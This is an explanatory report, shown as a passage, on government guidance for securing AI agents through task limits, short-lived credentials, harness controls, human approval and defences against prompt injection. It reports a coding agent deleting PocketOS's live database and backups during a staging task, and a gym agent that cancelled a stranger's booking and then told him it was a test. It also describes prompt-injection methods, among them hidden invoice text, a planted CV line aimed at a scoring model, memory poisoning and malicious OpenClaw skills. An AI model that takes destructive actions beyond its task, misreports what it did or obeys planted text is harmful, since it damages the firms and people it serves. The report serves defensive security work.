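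The Australians' own wording in that notice is more cautious than the May guidance. They ask that AI-specific measures "complement, not replace" established practice. In January, NIST had left the matter open, asking for comment on both the promise of existing cybersecurity approaches and possible gaps in them. The Five Eyes agencies also give advice that applies with or without an attacker. Until standards and testing methods mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put efficiency second to containment and the ability to reverse an action, which Andrew's agent lacked when it tried out a cancellation.

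## Limits on an agent's tasks, access and identity

Governments recommend that operators limit the damage an agent can do by choosing which tasks to give it and restricting what it can access while it does them. They largely agree about access but differ on how risky an agent's tasks may be.

### Which tasks an agent may have

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and its Five Eyes partners recommend the strictest limits. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They don't define "low-risk", but later in the document they advise classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, which is the closest they come to a test. Their examples of actions where an error would do serious harm are system resets, sending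 data out of the network and deleting critical records.

They also want operators to expand an agent's role in steps. An agent starts with little access and autonomy, perhaps in a sandbox, a closed environment where its actions have no outside effect. The operator keeps evaluating the agent, giving it more access and autonomy if it does well and less if it fails. At the pump maker, the invoice agent might spend its first weeks only reading orders and deliveries and writing recommendations, which a clerk compares with her own decisions. Next it could email suppliers, and only after that request payments, at first for small sums.

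The agencies don't say how long a stage should last or how few errors justify moving to the next one. If an agent gets 500 invoices right in a row, the firm can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.6% (the usual rule of thumb is three divided by the number of trials). At 1,000 invoices a month, that could still mean about six wrong payments a month. The estimate also assumes that future invoices will resemble past ones, so it doesn't cover invoices written by an attacker.

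The word "only" is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidance. On the same page, the agencies say that agents already support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure. Later they recommend that high-stakes actions require both the agreement of several agents and a human's approval, a safeguard needed only if agents take such actions. In the conclusion, they tell organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, which is much weaker than telling them to use agents for nothing else. In its notice of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate also encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI, starting with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy, privileges and scope. The low-risk limit is probably best read as a starting point for a technology that nobody can yet test well, although a compliance officer could cite the introduction alone as something close to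 a ban.

In its framework, Singapore's IMDA asks organisations to weigh the severity and likelihood of harm instead of setting such a ceiling. Severity depends on how much error the field tolerates, whether the agent reaches sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task, and two factors added in May, system complexity and outside agents. Organisations then restrict the agent, for example by giving it fewer tools or a fixed procedure, until they can accept the remaining risk.

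The table applies both approaches to the pump maker. Neither document classifies these tasks, so the answers are inferences.

| May the agent do this? | Five Eyes guidance | Singapore framework |
|---|---|---|
| Compare invoices with orders and deliveries | Yes, unless the firm treats its prices as sensitive | Yes, since the agent only reads |
| Email a supplier about missing valves | Probably, after a trial | Yes, if it can write only to suppliers |
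| Pay a supplier in the register | Doubtful, since the firm may not get the money back | Yes, with a cap on the sum |
| Change a supplier's bank details | No | Possible in principle, but hard to justify |

The main argument for the stricter rule is that it requires less guesswork. Under IMDA's method, a firm must estimate how likely its agent is to go wrong, and the people making the estimate often want to deploy the agent. The Five Eyes agencies warn that the results of current evaluations can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. A firm that knows how much harm an error would do, but not how often errors will happen, has good reason to decide based on the harm alone.

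The main argument against the strict rule is that agents then do less work. For office work such as handling invoices, this loss is much smaller than it first appears, because a firm can split the job between an agent and a clerk. Suppose a clerk needs six minutes per invoice, or 100 hours a month for 1,000 invoices. If the rule kept the agent away from invoices altogether, the firm would save none of that time. If the agent instead matches the documents and drafts each payment, and the clerk spends a minute checking and releasing it, the clerk's work falls to about 17 hours a month and the firm still saves 83.

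The strict rule is more of a drawback for tasks that depend on speed. ASD (2026) tells security chiefs that AI can significantly enhance cyber security, though poorly governed systems with excessive access can open new paths for attackers. An agent that disconnects infected laptops overnight is of little use if it has to wait for staff to arrive in the morning. Read literally, the rule excludes such an agent, because it must read security data, which is among the most sensitive data a firm has. NIST lists security agents among the possible uses for its project on agent identity and acknowledges their elevated risk. The strict rule is a sensible default for firms that can split the work, but the agencies would do better to state an exception for defenders than to leave them to infer one.

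### Access control, step by step

Controlling an agent's access requires identifying it, so the Five Eyes agencies want each agent to be a distinct "principal", the security term for anything that can hold its own rights. Each agent would have a secret cryptographic key, and other systems would use a matching public key to check that a request came from that agent. The operator would keep a registry of its agents, and systems would refuse any agent or key that isn't in it. Someone would also regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running, which should catch agents that employees set up for a trial and forgot.

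Giving an agent one's own password has quickly become a common way to grant it access, according to *Back to the Future*, a post by two NIST identity specialists. Running an agent on a laptop under the user's account has much the same effect. Either way, the firm will struggle to show who authorised a payment. NIST wants firms to bind the agent's own identifier to the person or system operating it. The log could then record "invoice agent, acting for Dana in accounts" instead of just "Dana".

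The next step is to issue credentials that expire quickly. Developers often give an agent an API key, a fixed string that a program sends with each request, because this is the fastest way to start a trial. The key doesn't prove who is sending it, so anyone who copies it can use it, and it usually gives access to everything the service offers. NIST notes that these keys are often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs. For high-impact actions, the Five Eyes agencies recommend just-in-time credentials, which the agent receives just before it acts and loses afterwards.

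The system then has to check permission for every action. The Five Eyes agencies describe a central "policy decision point", a service that approves or denies each request. When the invoice agent asks to pay $4,560, this service might check that the agent is in the registry, that its credential is still valid, that the supplier is in the supplier register, and that the amount matches the order. Older credentials typically carry a broad permission such as "payments". NIST points to a newer specification, Rich Authorization Requests, which allows far more detail, so a credential could cover only one payment of $4,560 for order 7316.

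Separation limits the damage when these checks fail. The Five Eyes agencies want high-risk agents kept in separate parts of the network. They also want agents to be unable to write to the logs, so that a hijacked agent can't erase evidence of its actions. They suggest dividing work among an "orchestrator" that plans, a "reader" that retrieves information, and an "actuator" that carries out actions. An invoice from a stranger would then go to the reader, which can't make payments.

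Finally, authority should shrink each time an agent hands it on. If the invoice agent calls a sub-agent to compare bank details and passes on its own credential, the sub-agent can also request payments, and the firm has gained nothing by splitting the work. The firm could instead let the sub-agent read one supplier's record for five minutes and prevent it from passing on any more access than that. The Five Eyes agencies would forbid agents to change their own privileges, and would require every delegation to have an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still under development, which would carry the details of the original request along the whole chain so that each system could check on whose behalf the last agent was acting.

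### A 90-day credential and a 15-minute one

Suppose the pump maker gives its invoice agent a credential for the payment system that lasts 90 days. Another firm gives the same kind of agent a new 15-minute credential for each invoice. A thief could use a stolen copy of the pump maker's credential for up to 90 days, which is 8,640 times as long as the other firm's credentials last.

This difference matters in the most common kind of leak. Suppose the agent's software accidentally writes the credential to a log, and a thief finds the log two days later. The 90-day credential would most likely still work, but the 15-minute one would have expired.

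The figure of 8,640 applies to one stolen copy, but some thieves can steal repeatedly. At 1,000 invoices a month, the second firm's agent handles about 50 on a working day. If the credentials for those invoices don't overlap, the agent holds a valid one for a total of 12.5 hours that day. A thief with lasting access to the agent's computer would therefore find a working credential about half the time, and could otherwise wait for the next one. The agent also has to prove its identity to the service that issues the credentials, and if it does so with a permanent secret, a thief can steal that instead.

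Both problems have remedies. With Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which NIST recommends to counter token theft, the agent signs each request with a private key, and a copied token is useless without that key. This stops a thief who finds a token in a log, but may not stop one who controls the computer and can make the agent's software sign requests. Another standard, SPIFFE, issues identities to running programs, and its companion software can check a program before confirming its identity. A firm that uses SPIFFE with this software can avoid storing a permanent password on disk.

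Short lifetimes do not stop an agent from misusing a credential it holds legitimately. If hidden text on an invoice leads the agent to request a payment to a thief, the system will issue a new credential for that payment, as it would for a payment based on a made-up stock figure. A short-lived credential can also be too broad, and an agent with access to everything can do a lot of harm in 15 minutes.

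### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where developers test changes before they reach customers, when it deleted the live customer database and the backups stored with it. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that this took a single request to Railway, which hosted the data.

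The request worked because of a token Crane had created so that his company could add and remove web domains, as he explains in heise online's *AI agent deletes data*. He says Railway gave no warning that the token also allowed everything else in its API, including the command that deletes stored data. He says he would never have stored the token if he had known. The latest backup he could find was three months old.

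Railway later recovered the data, but OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, still reports significant data loss and a 30-hour outage. The entry is labelled "AI generated", and Crane uses "30-hour" for his timeline of events, so the length of the outage is uncertain. Most public information about the case comes from Crane, who had reason to blame his suppliers, but Railway's response supports his main complaints. In Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, Railway says it is reassessing how finely its tokens can divide permissions, and that deletions through its API can now be undone for 48 hours. The API had lacked the instant undo that Railway's other products already had.

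Some of the limits in the official advice would have prevented the deletion in this case, but others would have made no difference.

The low-risk rule would probably have allowed the agent, since routine work in a staging environment is the sort of task a careful firm would try first. The agent was dangerous because it could reach a token unrelated to that task. A firm that assesses tasks therefore has to check everything the agent could access, because the task description won't show it.

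If the token had covered only domains, Railway's system would have refused the deletion request. But Crane had only partial control over this, since a customer can't limit a token more finely than the provider allows. The Five Eyes guidance tells operators to restrict privileges to the narrowest possible level, but that level often depends on the supplier.

A short-lived token would very likely have helped too, though more by luck. Crane had created the token earlier for another purpose, so if it had lasted only 15 minutes, it would probably have expired before the agent used it. If it had still been valid, the time limit would not have helped, because the agent needed only nine seconds.

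Checking each request only against the token's permissions would not have prevented the deletion, because the token carried the right to delete. The check would also have needed a rule, such as one barring programs working in staging from deleting live data.

Separation would have helped at two points. An agent confined to staging, with no route to the live systems, couldn't have sent the deletion request. And if the latest backups had been with a different provider under a different login, PocketOS could have restored the deleted data in an afternoon or so. Crane could have arranged both safeguards himself, and firms were using them long before there were agents.

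### Limits in the harness

An operator can write "never delete live data" into an agent's instructions, but this only adds text to the model's input, and the model may not follow it. If the harness has no tool for deleting data, or blocks the command, the model's output can't add the tool or remove the block.

In July, ASD noted the growing importance of harnesses, the software that carries out a model's requests, and in September it published separate guidance on how they influence security, governance and operational risk. *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*, a report from the Australian outlet iTnews, sums up the agency's advice as a call for harness controls. If no one can make a model reliably ignore hostile text, the dependable limits have to be in the harness.

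The harness can only limit what passes through it, though. Coding agents usually have a command line, which can run nearly any program on the computer. An agent could use it to send a deletion request to a hosting company without using a tool called "delete". The operator then has to restrict which files the agent can read and which outside addresses it can contact. NIST recommends running agents on local computers in a hardened harness, or in a sandbox such as a tightly controlled container, which is a sealed-off part of the machine with its own files and network rules.

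### Identity systems built for people and scripts

Some critics think the official approach relies too heavily on identity systems that weren't designed for agents. Those systems cover people, who log in and act at human speed, and service accounts, which are logins for programs that do the same thing every time. Aegis Labs (2026), a little-known group promoting its own specification, told NIST that agents are a third class of actor and need a separate model of authorisation. *AI agents don’t need to break in*, an opinion piece in Information Age, makes a similar point, that organisations have governed automated logins for years but those logins, unlike agents, follow a script.

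NIST's specialists reply that the basic standards already exist and need to evolve, and that most current failures are old ones, such as shared passwords and keys that never expire. They are right about identity, because a certificate shows which program sent a request whether that program follows a script or runs on a language model. The critics have a better case on authorisation. To apply least privilege, someone has to know what access a task needs. A programmer can read a payroll script and list every permission it needs, but nobody can do that for an agent that chooses its own steps.

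In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST asks how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed" (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It also asks whether an agent's identity should last or exist only for one task, how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, and how to record its actions so that nobody can alter the record or deny having authorised them.

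The paper outlines a possible project rather than setting rules. NIST's cybersecurity centre would build working examples from commercial products and publish a practice guide. The project could cover security agents, agents for everyday office work, and agents that write and release software. The paper lists existing standards that might be useful, including OAuth, which lets a person give a program limited access without sharing a password, and SCIM, which is used to create, update and remove accounts across many systems.

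The project covers only agents inside an organisation, where the organisation controls both the agent and the systems it uses. It may address external agents from untrusted sources later. For now, it would not help the gym in Melbourne whose booking system received requests from a member's personal assistant. NIST acknowledges in its post that external agents are the harder problem, because a business has little control over a customer's agent and may be unable to tell it from the customer. FIDO, an industry body, is looking at ways to issue agents with credentials tied to their users, but that work is at an early stage.

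The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice of a conference talk by one of the paper's four authors. NIST has since released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which still describes the project as a potential one.

NIST's other project in this area is further from completion. NIST proposes "overlays" for its Special Publication 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls. An overlay picks out the controls that matter for one kind of system and adds advice on applying them. The proposed overlays cover five uses of AI, with one for single agents and another for systems of several agents. Digital Health Insights describes the single agents as things like coding assistants that act on their own within a company.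 NIST says the overlays will be optional.

NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, has no draft overlay for agents. NIST last updated the page on 20 October 2026, to change the name. In a January outline, NIST (2026) put the two agent overlays together in the last of five volumes and planned to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. NIST had first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, but the January outline moved this to between April and June 2026. The October page lists nothing newer than that outline, so a finished agent overlay in 2027 looks optimistic.

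The outline shows what an overlay might look like. Under its sample entry on least privilege, organisations should authorise only the minimum access rights for the users, services, models and data pipelines of a predictive AI system, such as one that forecasts when machines will break down. A security team can list those rights for that kind of system. The agent volume will need more than a copy of this entry to answer the question in the concept paper.

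### When narrow permissions add up

Even with better standards, least privilege has a weakness, because several narrow permissions can together allow something nobody meant to permit. A reader commenting under NIST's post complained that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does within that reach.

Suppose the pump maker's harness holds any payment above $4,000 for approval, and a dishonest supplier sends ten false invoices for $3,900 each. If the agent accepts them, it pays out $39,000 without human review. Each payment is within the agent's permissions, so checking the requests one at a time finds nothing wrong. A $10,000 cap on the daily total per supplier would allow the first two payments and stop the third.

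Permissions to read data and to send messages can each be reasonable but together let an agent leak the firm's prices. The agent needs to see purchase prices and email suppliers. While sorting out a late delivery, it might tell one supplier what a competitor charges because this seems useful. Booth and colleagues list this problem among their open questions, asking how anyone can decide how sensitive an answer is when an agent has combined data from several sources, and whether the user may see it.

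Dividing the work between a reader and an actuator helps only if little passes between them. If the reader sends free text, that text can include the competitor's price. The firm could have the reader fill in a short form, with fields for the order number and how many items are missing, and let the email agent see only the form. This gives up some of the flexibility that made an agent attractive, and someone has to design a form for each kind of hand-off.

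An operator can't foresee every harmful combination or shortcut. NIST's specialists warn that even a strictly limited agent may exploit a flaw or find a forgotten credential that gives it more access. Daily caps on money paid, records read or messages sent are useful because they don't depend on predicting how the agent will act, provided that the firm counts the total across all its agents. Otherwise, three agents with a cap of $10,000 each can pay the same supplier $30,000 in a day.

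## Hostile instructions and third-party components

Permissions and caps limit what an agent can do after an attacker takes control of it. Governments also want operators to make that takeover harder. Most of their advice concerns two routes an attacker can use, the text that the agent reads and the add-ons that the operator installs.

### Why a model can't keep instructions and data apart

The model receives the pump maker's instructions and a supplier's invoice as one stream of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the same calculation on all of them to predict the next token.

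Developers use the harness to label the firm's instructions and the invoice differently, and they can train a model to give priority to whatever follows the firm's label. But the labels are tokens too, so they make the model more likely to follow the firm rather than the invoice but don't guarantee it.

When a chatbot follows a hostile instruction, the usual result is a bad answer. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in his CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve him for interview. A person can still read the CV and disagree with the model.

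An agent with the same weakness can act on hostile instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners describe a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Every tool that fetches text gives attackers another way to reach the agent, and the agencies single out web search because it puts text written by strangers into the model's context.

The *Case Study* (2026) from Singapore's IMDA, on the open-source agent OpenClaw, warns that hostile text saved to an agent's long-term memory can survive a restart and affect later tasks. An attacker can also plant several notes that each look harmless but form an instruction when the agent combines them. A filter that checks one message at a time would probably pass them all.

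### The British argument that it may never be fixed

On 8 December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a post by David C, a technical director there. He wrote it because he had noticed that many security specialists mistake prompt injection for a new version of SQL injection, a flaw they have known about for nearly 30 years and know how to fix.

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly built website pastes whatever a visitor types into a command, so a visitor who types SQL can change what the database does. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query. They send the database a command with a blank in it and send the visitor's text separately, so the text can only fill the blank.

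SQL injection could be fixed because a database handles instructions and data differently. David C's main premise is that a language model does not, since it only predicts the next token. He adds that the usual countermeasures (detecting attacks, training models to prefer genuine instructions, marking outside text as data) try to impose this distinction on a technology that lacks it. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fixed the way SQL injection was. He therefore calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a confused deputy whose confusion programmers cannot remove.

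In most places he writes that the problem may never be fully fixed, but in one he argues flatly that the risk can't be mitigated. The Australian Signals Directorate seems to hold the stronger view, if the iTnews headline from September is a fair summary. The more cautious view is easier to defend, because a model without a built-in distinction might still learn one.

His advice treats the weakness as permanent. Developers should assume that anyone who can get text to the model might be able to use all its tools directly, and should restrict those tools with ordinary software that contains no language model. Marking outside text as data is worth doing because it makes attacks harder. Blocking known phrases is a poor defence because an attacker can keep rephrasing the attack. Firms should distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. They should also log failed tool calls, since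 an attacker will probably need several attempts and the early ones may appear in the logs. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a bad use for a language model.

He also passes on a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A supplier may send the pump maker an invoice but has no authority to make the firm pay, so an agent that has just read the invoice should be unable to request a payment. The pump maker's agent breaks this rule every time it does its job. To comply, the firm would have to leave the payment to a program that never reads the invoice's text.

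### Whether training or system design could solve it

Some researchers expect better training to solve the problem. Models learn many distinctions that nobody built in, such as the one between French and Italian, and they could learn to tell an operator's orders from the text of an invoice in the same way. Agents could be useful without doing this perfectly, just as firms employ clerks who sometimes pay fake invoices.

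An attacker can keep trying. If training reduces an attack's success rate to one in 1,000, an attacker who sends 1,000 different versions has about a 63% chance that at least one works, assuming each has an independent chance. Emails cost almost nothing to send, and the attacker may be able to practise on a copy of the same model. An agent that starts afresh with each email also won't grow suspicious after ten strange invoices, as a clerk would. Repeated attempts don't help against a parameterised query, because it keeps input separate from the database command. A one-in-1,000 risk might be acceptable for an agent that sorts newsletters, but not for one that can empty a bank account.

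System design is the more promising approach, and David C recommends it. He points to a 2025 paper by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, and to a second paper, by some of the same people, on which designs suit which uses. The general idea is to accept that hostile text may fool the model and to build the rest of the system to limit the harm if it does.

At the pump maker, the harness could set the steps before any model sees the invoice: look up the order, look up the delivery, compare, then pay the invoice or refer it. A model with no tools would read the invoice and return only an order number, a quantity and a sum. Hidden text could make it return a wrong number, but ordinary code would compare that number with the firm's own records. This design guarantees that hidden text cannot add a step, even though the model is as easy to fool as before.

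An agent with a fixed plan can't change course in response to what it reads, as the invoice agent did to deal with the twenty missing valves. The design suits a general assistant even less. Someone who tells an assistant to deal with his inbox wants it to act on some of what strangers write, such as a request to move a meeting. Even a person might be unsure which emails contain instructions to follow.

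Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether a fix means that a model never obeys planted text, or only that planted text can't cause an unauthorised action. David C is probably right that nobody should wait for the first. Careful design can come close to the second for narrow, repetitive work, though not yet for open-ended assistants. His advice to limit an agent's privileges is safer under either definition, because a firm that follows it loses little if training later succeeds. The history of SQL injection also supports him. It peaked around 2010, when most of the websites that depended on SQL had done nothing about it, and it took a decade of data leaks before better defaults became normal.

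### Official advice on outside text

IMDA advises users to treat web pages, documents, emails and add-ons as potentially untrusted, and to let an agent retrieve data only from trusted sources. The second recommendation is hard to apply to email, because anyone can send one. A trusted source can also contain text from a stranger, such as a comment under a news article or an invoice sent from a real supplier's hacked email account.

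The Five Eyes agencies want checks at every point where information enters or leaves the system. They say developers should validate and clean all inputs, filter for prompt injection, and use semantic analysis, which looks at a text's meaning instead of particular phrases. According to the agencies, such controls can only "partially mitigate" the common risks. They also want operators to check tools' replies, which can contain instructions, compare the critical parts of an agent's output with several sources, and use software that detects data leaks.

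Some of the agencies' recommendations are hard to reconcile with the argument of David C, whose own agency co-wrote the guidance. They say that agents should consider how trustworthy a data source is when making decisions, and that developers should give the prompt a clear hierarchy of instructions. Both measures rely on the model to do what he says it can't do reliably. The agencies also suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy before the first carries them out. The second agent is normally a language model too, and may make the same mistake if it reads the same hostile text. Showing it only the proposed action would be safer.

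These measures do no harm as extra layers of protection. But the agencies list them alongside hard limits without ranking the two, so a firm could install a filter, revise its prompts and believe it had done most of what is needed to secure its agent.

IMDA warns that instructions in a prompt "are not fail-safe", and wants the critical safeguards (the off switch, the logs and the rules on outgoing connections) in a separate layer that the agent can't change. It also recommends sending all outgoing traffic through a proxy, a program that decides which outside services the agent may contact. If hidden text makes the invoice agent try to send purchase prices to an unknown address, the proxy refuses the connection whatever the model has produced. The proxy can also hold the agent's credentials. The agent sends a placeholder and the proxy swaps in the real credential, so the agent never holds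 the password and can't reveal it.

### Tools, add-ons and the inventory

An agent's operator seldom writes all of its parts. A coding assistant may use one company's model, another company's harness, and a dozen connectors from people the operator doesn't know. The Five Eyes agencies warn that a compromised component can be very hard to detect inside an agent because agents are opaque.

Users of the AI agent OpenClaw extend it with "skills", files that tell it how to do a particular job. Many download them from ClawHub, a public marketplace where anyone can submit a skill. According to IMDA, the security firm Koi Security found 341 malicious skills there on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February. Some were disguised as video downloaders or cryptocurrency trackers and installed a program that steals data from Apple computers.

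Skills are hard to vet because they can do harm through ordinary sentences that enter the model's context, whereas a conventional malicious program contains code that a scanner may recognise. A skill that does this is in effect a prompt injection contained in something the user chose to install.

IMDA would trust a skill if its source code is open to inspection, a known publisher maintains it, "and/or" there is verifiable evidence of how it was built and released. This wording is lenient because it lets open code suffice, even if nobody has inspected it. IMDA's warning signs are more useful. It tells users to avoid skills that haven't been maintained recently and skills that ask for more access than their purpose needs, such as a video downloader that asks for access to passwords.

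The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say developers should check that each outside component comes from a trusted source and is up to date, and keep a registry of approved components. They also say agents should be able to use only approved versions of tools on an approved list, and that someone should regularly recheck those versions. The agencies refer buyers to US advice on the software bill of materials, an inventory of the components in a piece of software. If the pump maker learns that one version of its PDF reader contains malware, it can use such an inventory to find which of its agents use that version.

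An inventory lists a skill's name and version but doesn't show whether the skill contains hostile instructions. It can also go out of date without any action by the firm, because some tools load new packages while they run, and a connector on a supplier's server can change overnight. The agencies want agents to prove cryptographically that they are running the expected code, which would expose a tampered program but not a hostile reply from a genuine one. For connectors on a supplier's server, the operator still relies on checking replies and limiting what the agent can do with them.

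### One product, several governments

OpenClaw appeared in November 2025 as a hobby project. By April 2026 its makers claimed more than three million users, according to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026). Several countries issued official warnings about it within a few months, which gives a rare chance to compare how governments respond to the same agent.

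| Issuer | Date in 2026 | What it issued |
|---|---|---|
| China's National Vulnerability Database, under the industry ministry | 5 February | Notice on public exposure, permissions and credentials |
| Dutch data-protection authority | 12 February | Warning of major security risks |
| CNCERT, China's emergency response team for computer networks | 10 March | Risk alert |
| China's National Vulnerability Database | 11 March | "Six dos and six don'ts" |
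| CNCERT and the Cyber Security Association of China | 22 March | Guidance for users, companies, cloud providers and developers |
| TC260, China's cybersecurity standards body | 31 March | Draft practice guide |
| IMDA | 14 May | Case study applying the Singapore framework |
| Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) | 28 May | Advisory based on the case study |

China issued the first warnings and the most. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the February notice urged users to close unnecessary public access and strengthen identity checks. In March, CNCERT criticised OpenClaw's "inherently weak default security configurations" in a post quoted by The Hacker News (2026). Yicai's *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* reports that CNCERT also warned that attackers could take full control of a user's system and that hidden instructions in web pages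 could trick the agent. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team, passed on the warning within a week in *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026), and IMDA lists the later Chinese guidance among its references.

IMDA's details support the complaint about defaults. OpenClaw gets all the privileges of the user account that installs it. Once connected to a shared chat channel, it may follow instructions from anyone there. By late April, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to it, over ten of them critical, meaning that a stranger could easily take over the system remotely. Most of the official advice would therefore make sense for any badly secured program with too much access, even one without a language model.

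The agencies agree that users should keep OpenClaw away from everyday work computers and sensitive data, avoid running it as an administrator, and install add-ons only from trusted sources. They disagree about how much isolation is enough. CGTN (2026) reports that the Chinese guidance of 22 March recommends dedicated devices, virtual machines or containers for ordinary users. IMDA prefers a dedicated device or a separate cloud instance, and warns that basic containers or virtual machines may not be enough without further measures, such as restrictions on outgoing traffic. IMDA's position is stronger, because isolation protects the rest of the computer but not an email account that the agent can reach over the internet.

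Their advice on updates also differs. CNCERT's alert told users to disable automatic updates but watch for security patches and install them promptly, according to CGTN (2026). CSA's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) tells people to keep the program updated. Automatic updates can deliver a tampered version before anyone notices, while manual updates leave known vulnerabilities open until the user acts. OpenClaw had released over 100 updates by 27 April, more than one every two days since its launch. A company with a security team could install these manually, but most individuals would not, so CSA's advice is more realistic for them.

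The Chinese guidance also covered how agents are hosted and used. Cui (2026), in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*, notes that many installations were directly exposed to the public internet. The guidance asks cloud providers to assess and harden their hosts, and a provider that secures its standard set-up can correct this exposure for thousands of customers at once. The 11 March list went through typical uses one by one, including office work and financial trading, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12): MIIT Warns of Security Risks in OpenClaw* (2026). TC260's draft covers the steps from installation to removal and addresses "shadow agents" that employees set up without approval. It excludes commercial products, according to MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026), although hidden text on a web page can mislead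 commercial agents too.

Privacy regulators in the Netherlands and Hong Kong issued warnings. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) told its staff and students about a statement by the city's privacy commissioner on the system permissions that such agents may request. The Dutch warning led to questions about the law. In an answer published by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2026), the government cited the warning and discussed which EU rules might cover the models behind such agents.

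Governments also differ on whether people should use OpenClaw. Universitas Gadjah Mada (2026), an Indonesian university, reports second-hand that China has barred government bodies, state-owned companies and major banks from installing it on office devices. IMDA says it wants people to use such agents within clear limits rather than avoid them, but it tells companies to keep the open-source version out of critical systems and individuals not to use it for financial transactions.

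IMDA acknowledges that users must trade safety against usefulness. CSA tells individuals to keep passwords, financial records and personal information out of OpenClaw's reach. Someone who followed this advice strictly couldn't connect it to an ordinary email account or calendar, though managing these is among the main reasons to have a personal assistant. Many users will probably connect them anyway, and their protection will then depend largely on which actions the agent can take without their approval.

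## Human approval and responsibility

Governments want people to remain responsible for what agents do and to approve the most consequential actions before agents take them. Responsibility depends on approval, because a firm can hardly hold a clerk responsible for an agent's payment if she had no chance to stop it.

### Who answers for an agent

IMDA says the organisation deploying an agent and the people overseeing it remain accountable for its actions. It also names the other parties: the companies that make the model, the platform, the tools and the finished agent, and the people who use it. One company can fill several of these roles. The framework is written for deployers (its word for operators), so it mostly presents suppliers' duties as things a deployer should ask for. The Five Eyes agencies instead state whether each part of their advice is for developers, vendors or operators.

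| Party | Singapore framework | Five Eyes guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Part of the chain, but with no list of duties of its own | Give each agent an identity, build in logs and points where people can step in, train and test the agent |
| Vendor | Disclose what the agent can do and how it handles data, and offer narrow keys and logs, if the deployer asks | Shares the advice on development, deployment and operation |
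| Deployer or operator | Stays accountable, and divides duties among leaders, product teams, security teams and users | Limit and monitor the agent, and say who is responsible for errors |
| User | Follow usage policies, attend training, report faults | No separate advice |

If the vendor offered the pump maker neither logs nor access keys with limited permissions, IMDA would have the pump maker consider switching suppliers, building its own agent, or using the vendor's agent for less sensitive work.

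IMDA uses PwC Singapore as an example of how a company can divide duties. PwC Singapore uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. The owner of the use case confirms that the system serves a real business need and that people oversee it properly. A risk team advises on controls and access. The team that built the system maintains it and watches for changes in the underlying model, so that users don't have to. The users check each draft for accuracy and completeness before anyone relies on it. This is one of more than a dozen examples that companies contributed and IMDA added in May 2026. None of the companies reports how often its reviewers reject what an agent proposes.

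One dimension of IMDA's framework, end-user responsibility, divides users into two groups. People who only interact with an agent, such as customers, should be told that it is an agent, what it may do, how it uses their data, and which human to contact if it goes wrong. Employees who work with agents also need training. The software company Workday gives users of its recruiting agent a factsheet that lists what the agent can do, such as summarising candidates' profiles, and what it can't, such as making hiring decisions.

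IMDA also suggests that a deployer could ask users to double-check everything an agent tells them. This is reasonable for a PwC consultant who has the source documents, but not for a customer who asks a support agent about a refund and can't see the company's records. The frameworks also give little guidance on how to share the blame when several parties contribute to a loss. At PocketOS, for instance, the founder, the hosting company and the agent all contributed. IMDA says organisations should settle obligations in their contracts, which leaves anything the contracts don't cover to liability law.

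### Which actions need approval, and who decides

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that an agent should never carry out a high-impact action without prior human approval. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions count as high-impact. The agencies also want the system to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

The rule about who decides when approval is needed is sensible, because an agent that misreads its task may also misjudge the risk. Andrew's agent in Melbourne cancelled a stranger's gym booking and told him this was a test. But the agencies also tell operators to set agents to stop and call a human in uncertain situations. If the agent's own model has to recognise the uncertainty, the agent is making part of the decision. The two pieces of advice are compatible only if the agent can add approval points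 but not remove them.

Some commercial products fit the rule poorly. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, found that the only alternative to constant prompts is often to let a second language model approve actions, and that users may have little or no control over that model. An operator who chooses this option hands all later approvals to the second model. This may still comply with the letter of the guidance, because the second model is separate from the agent.

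IMDA lists four kinds of checkpoint:

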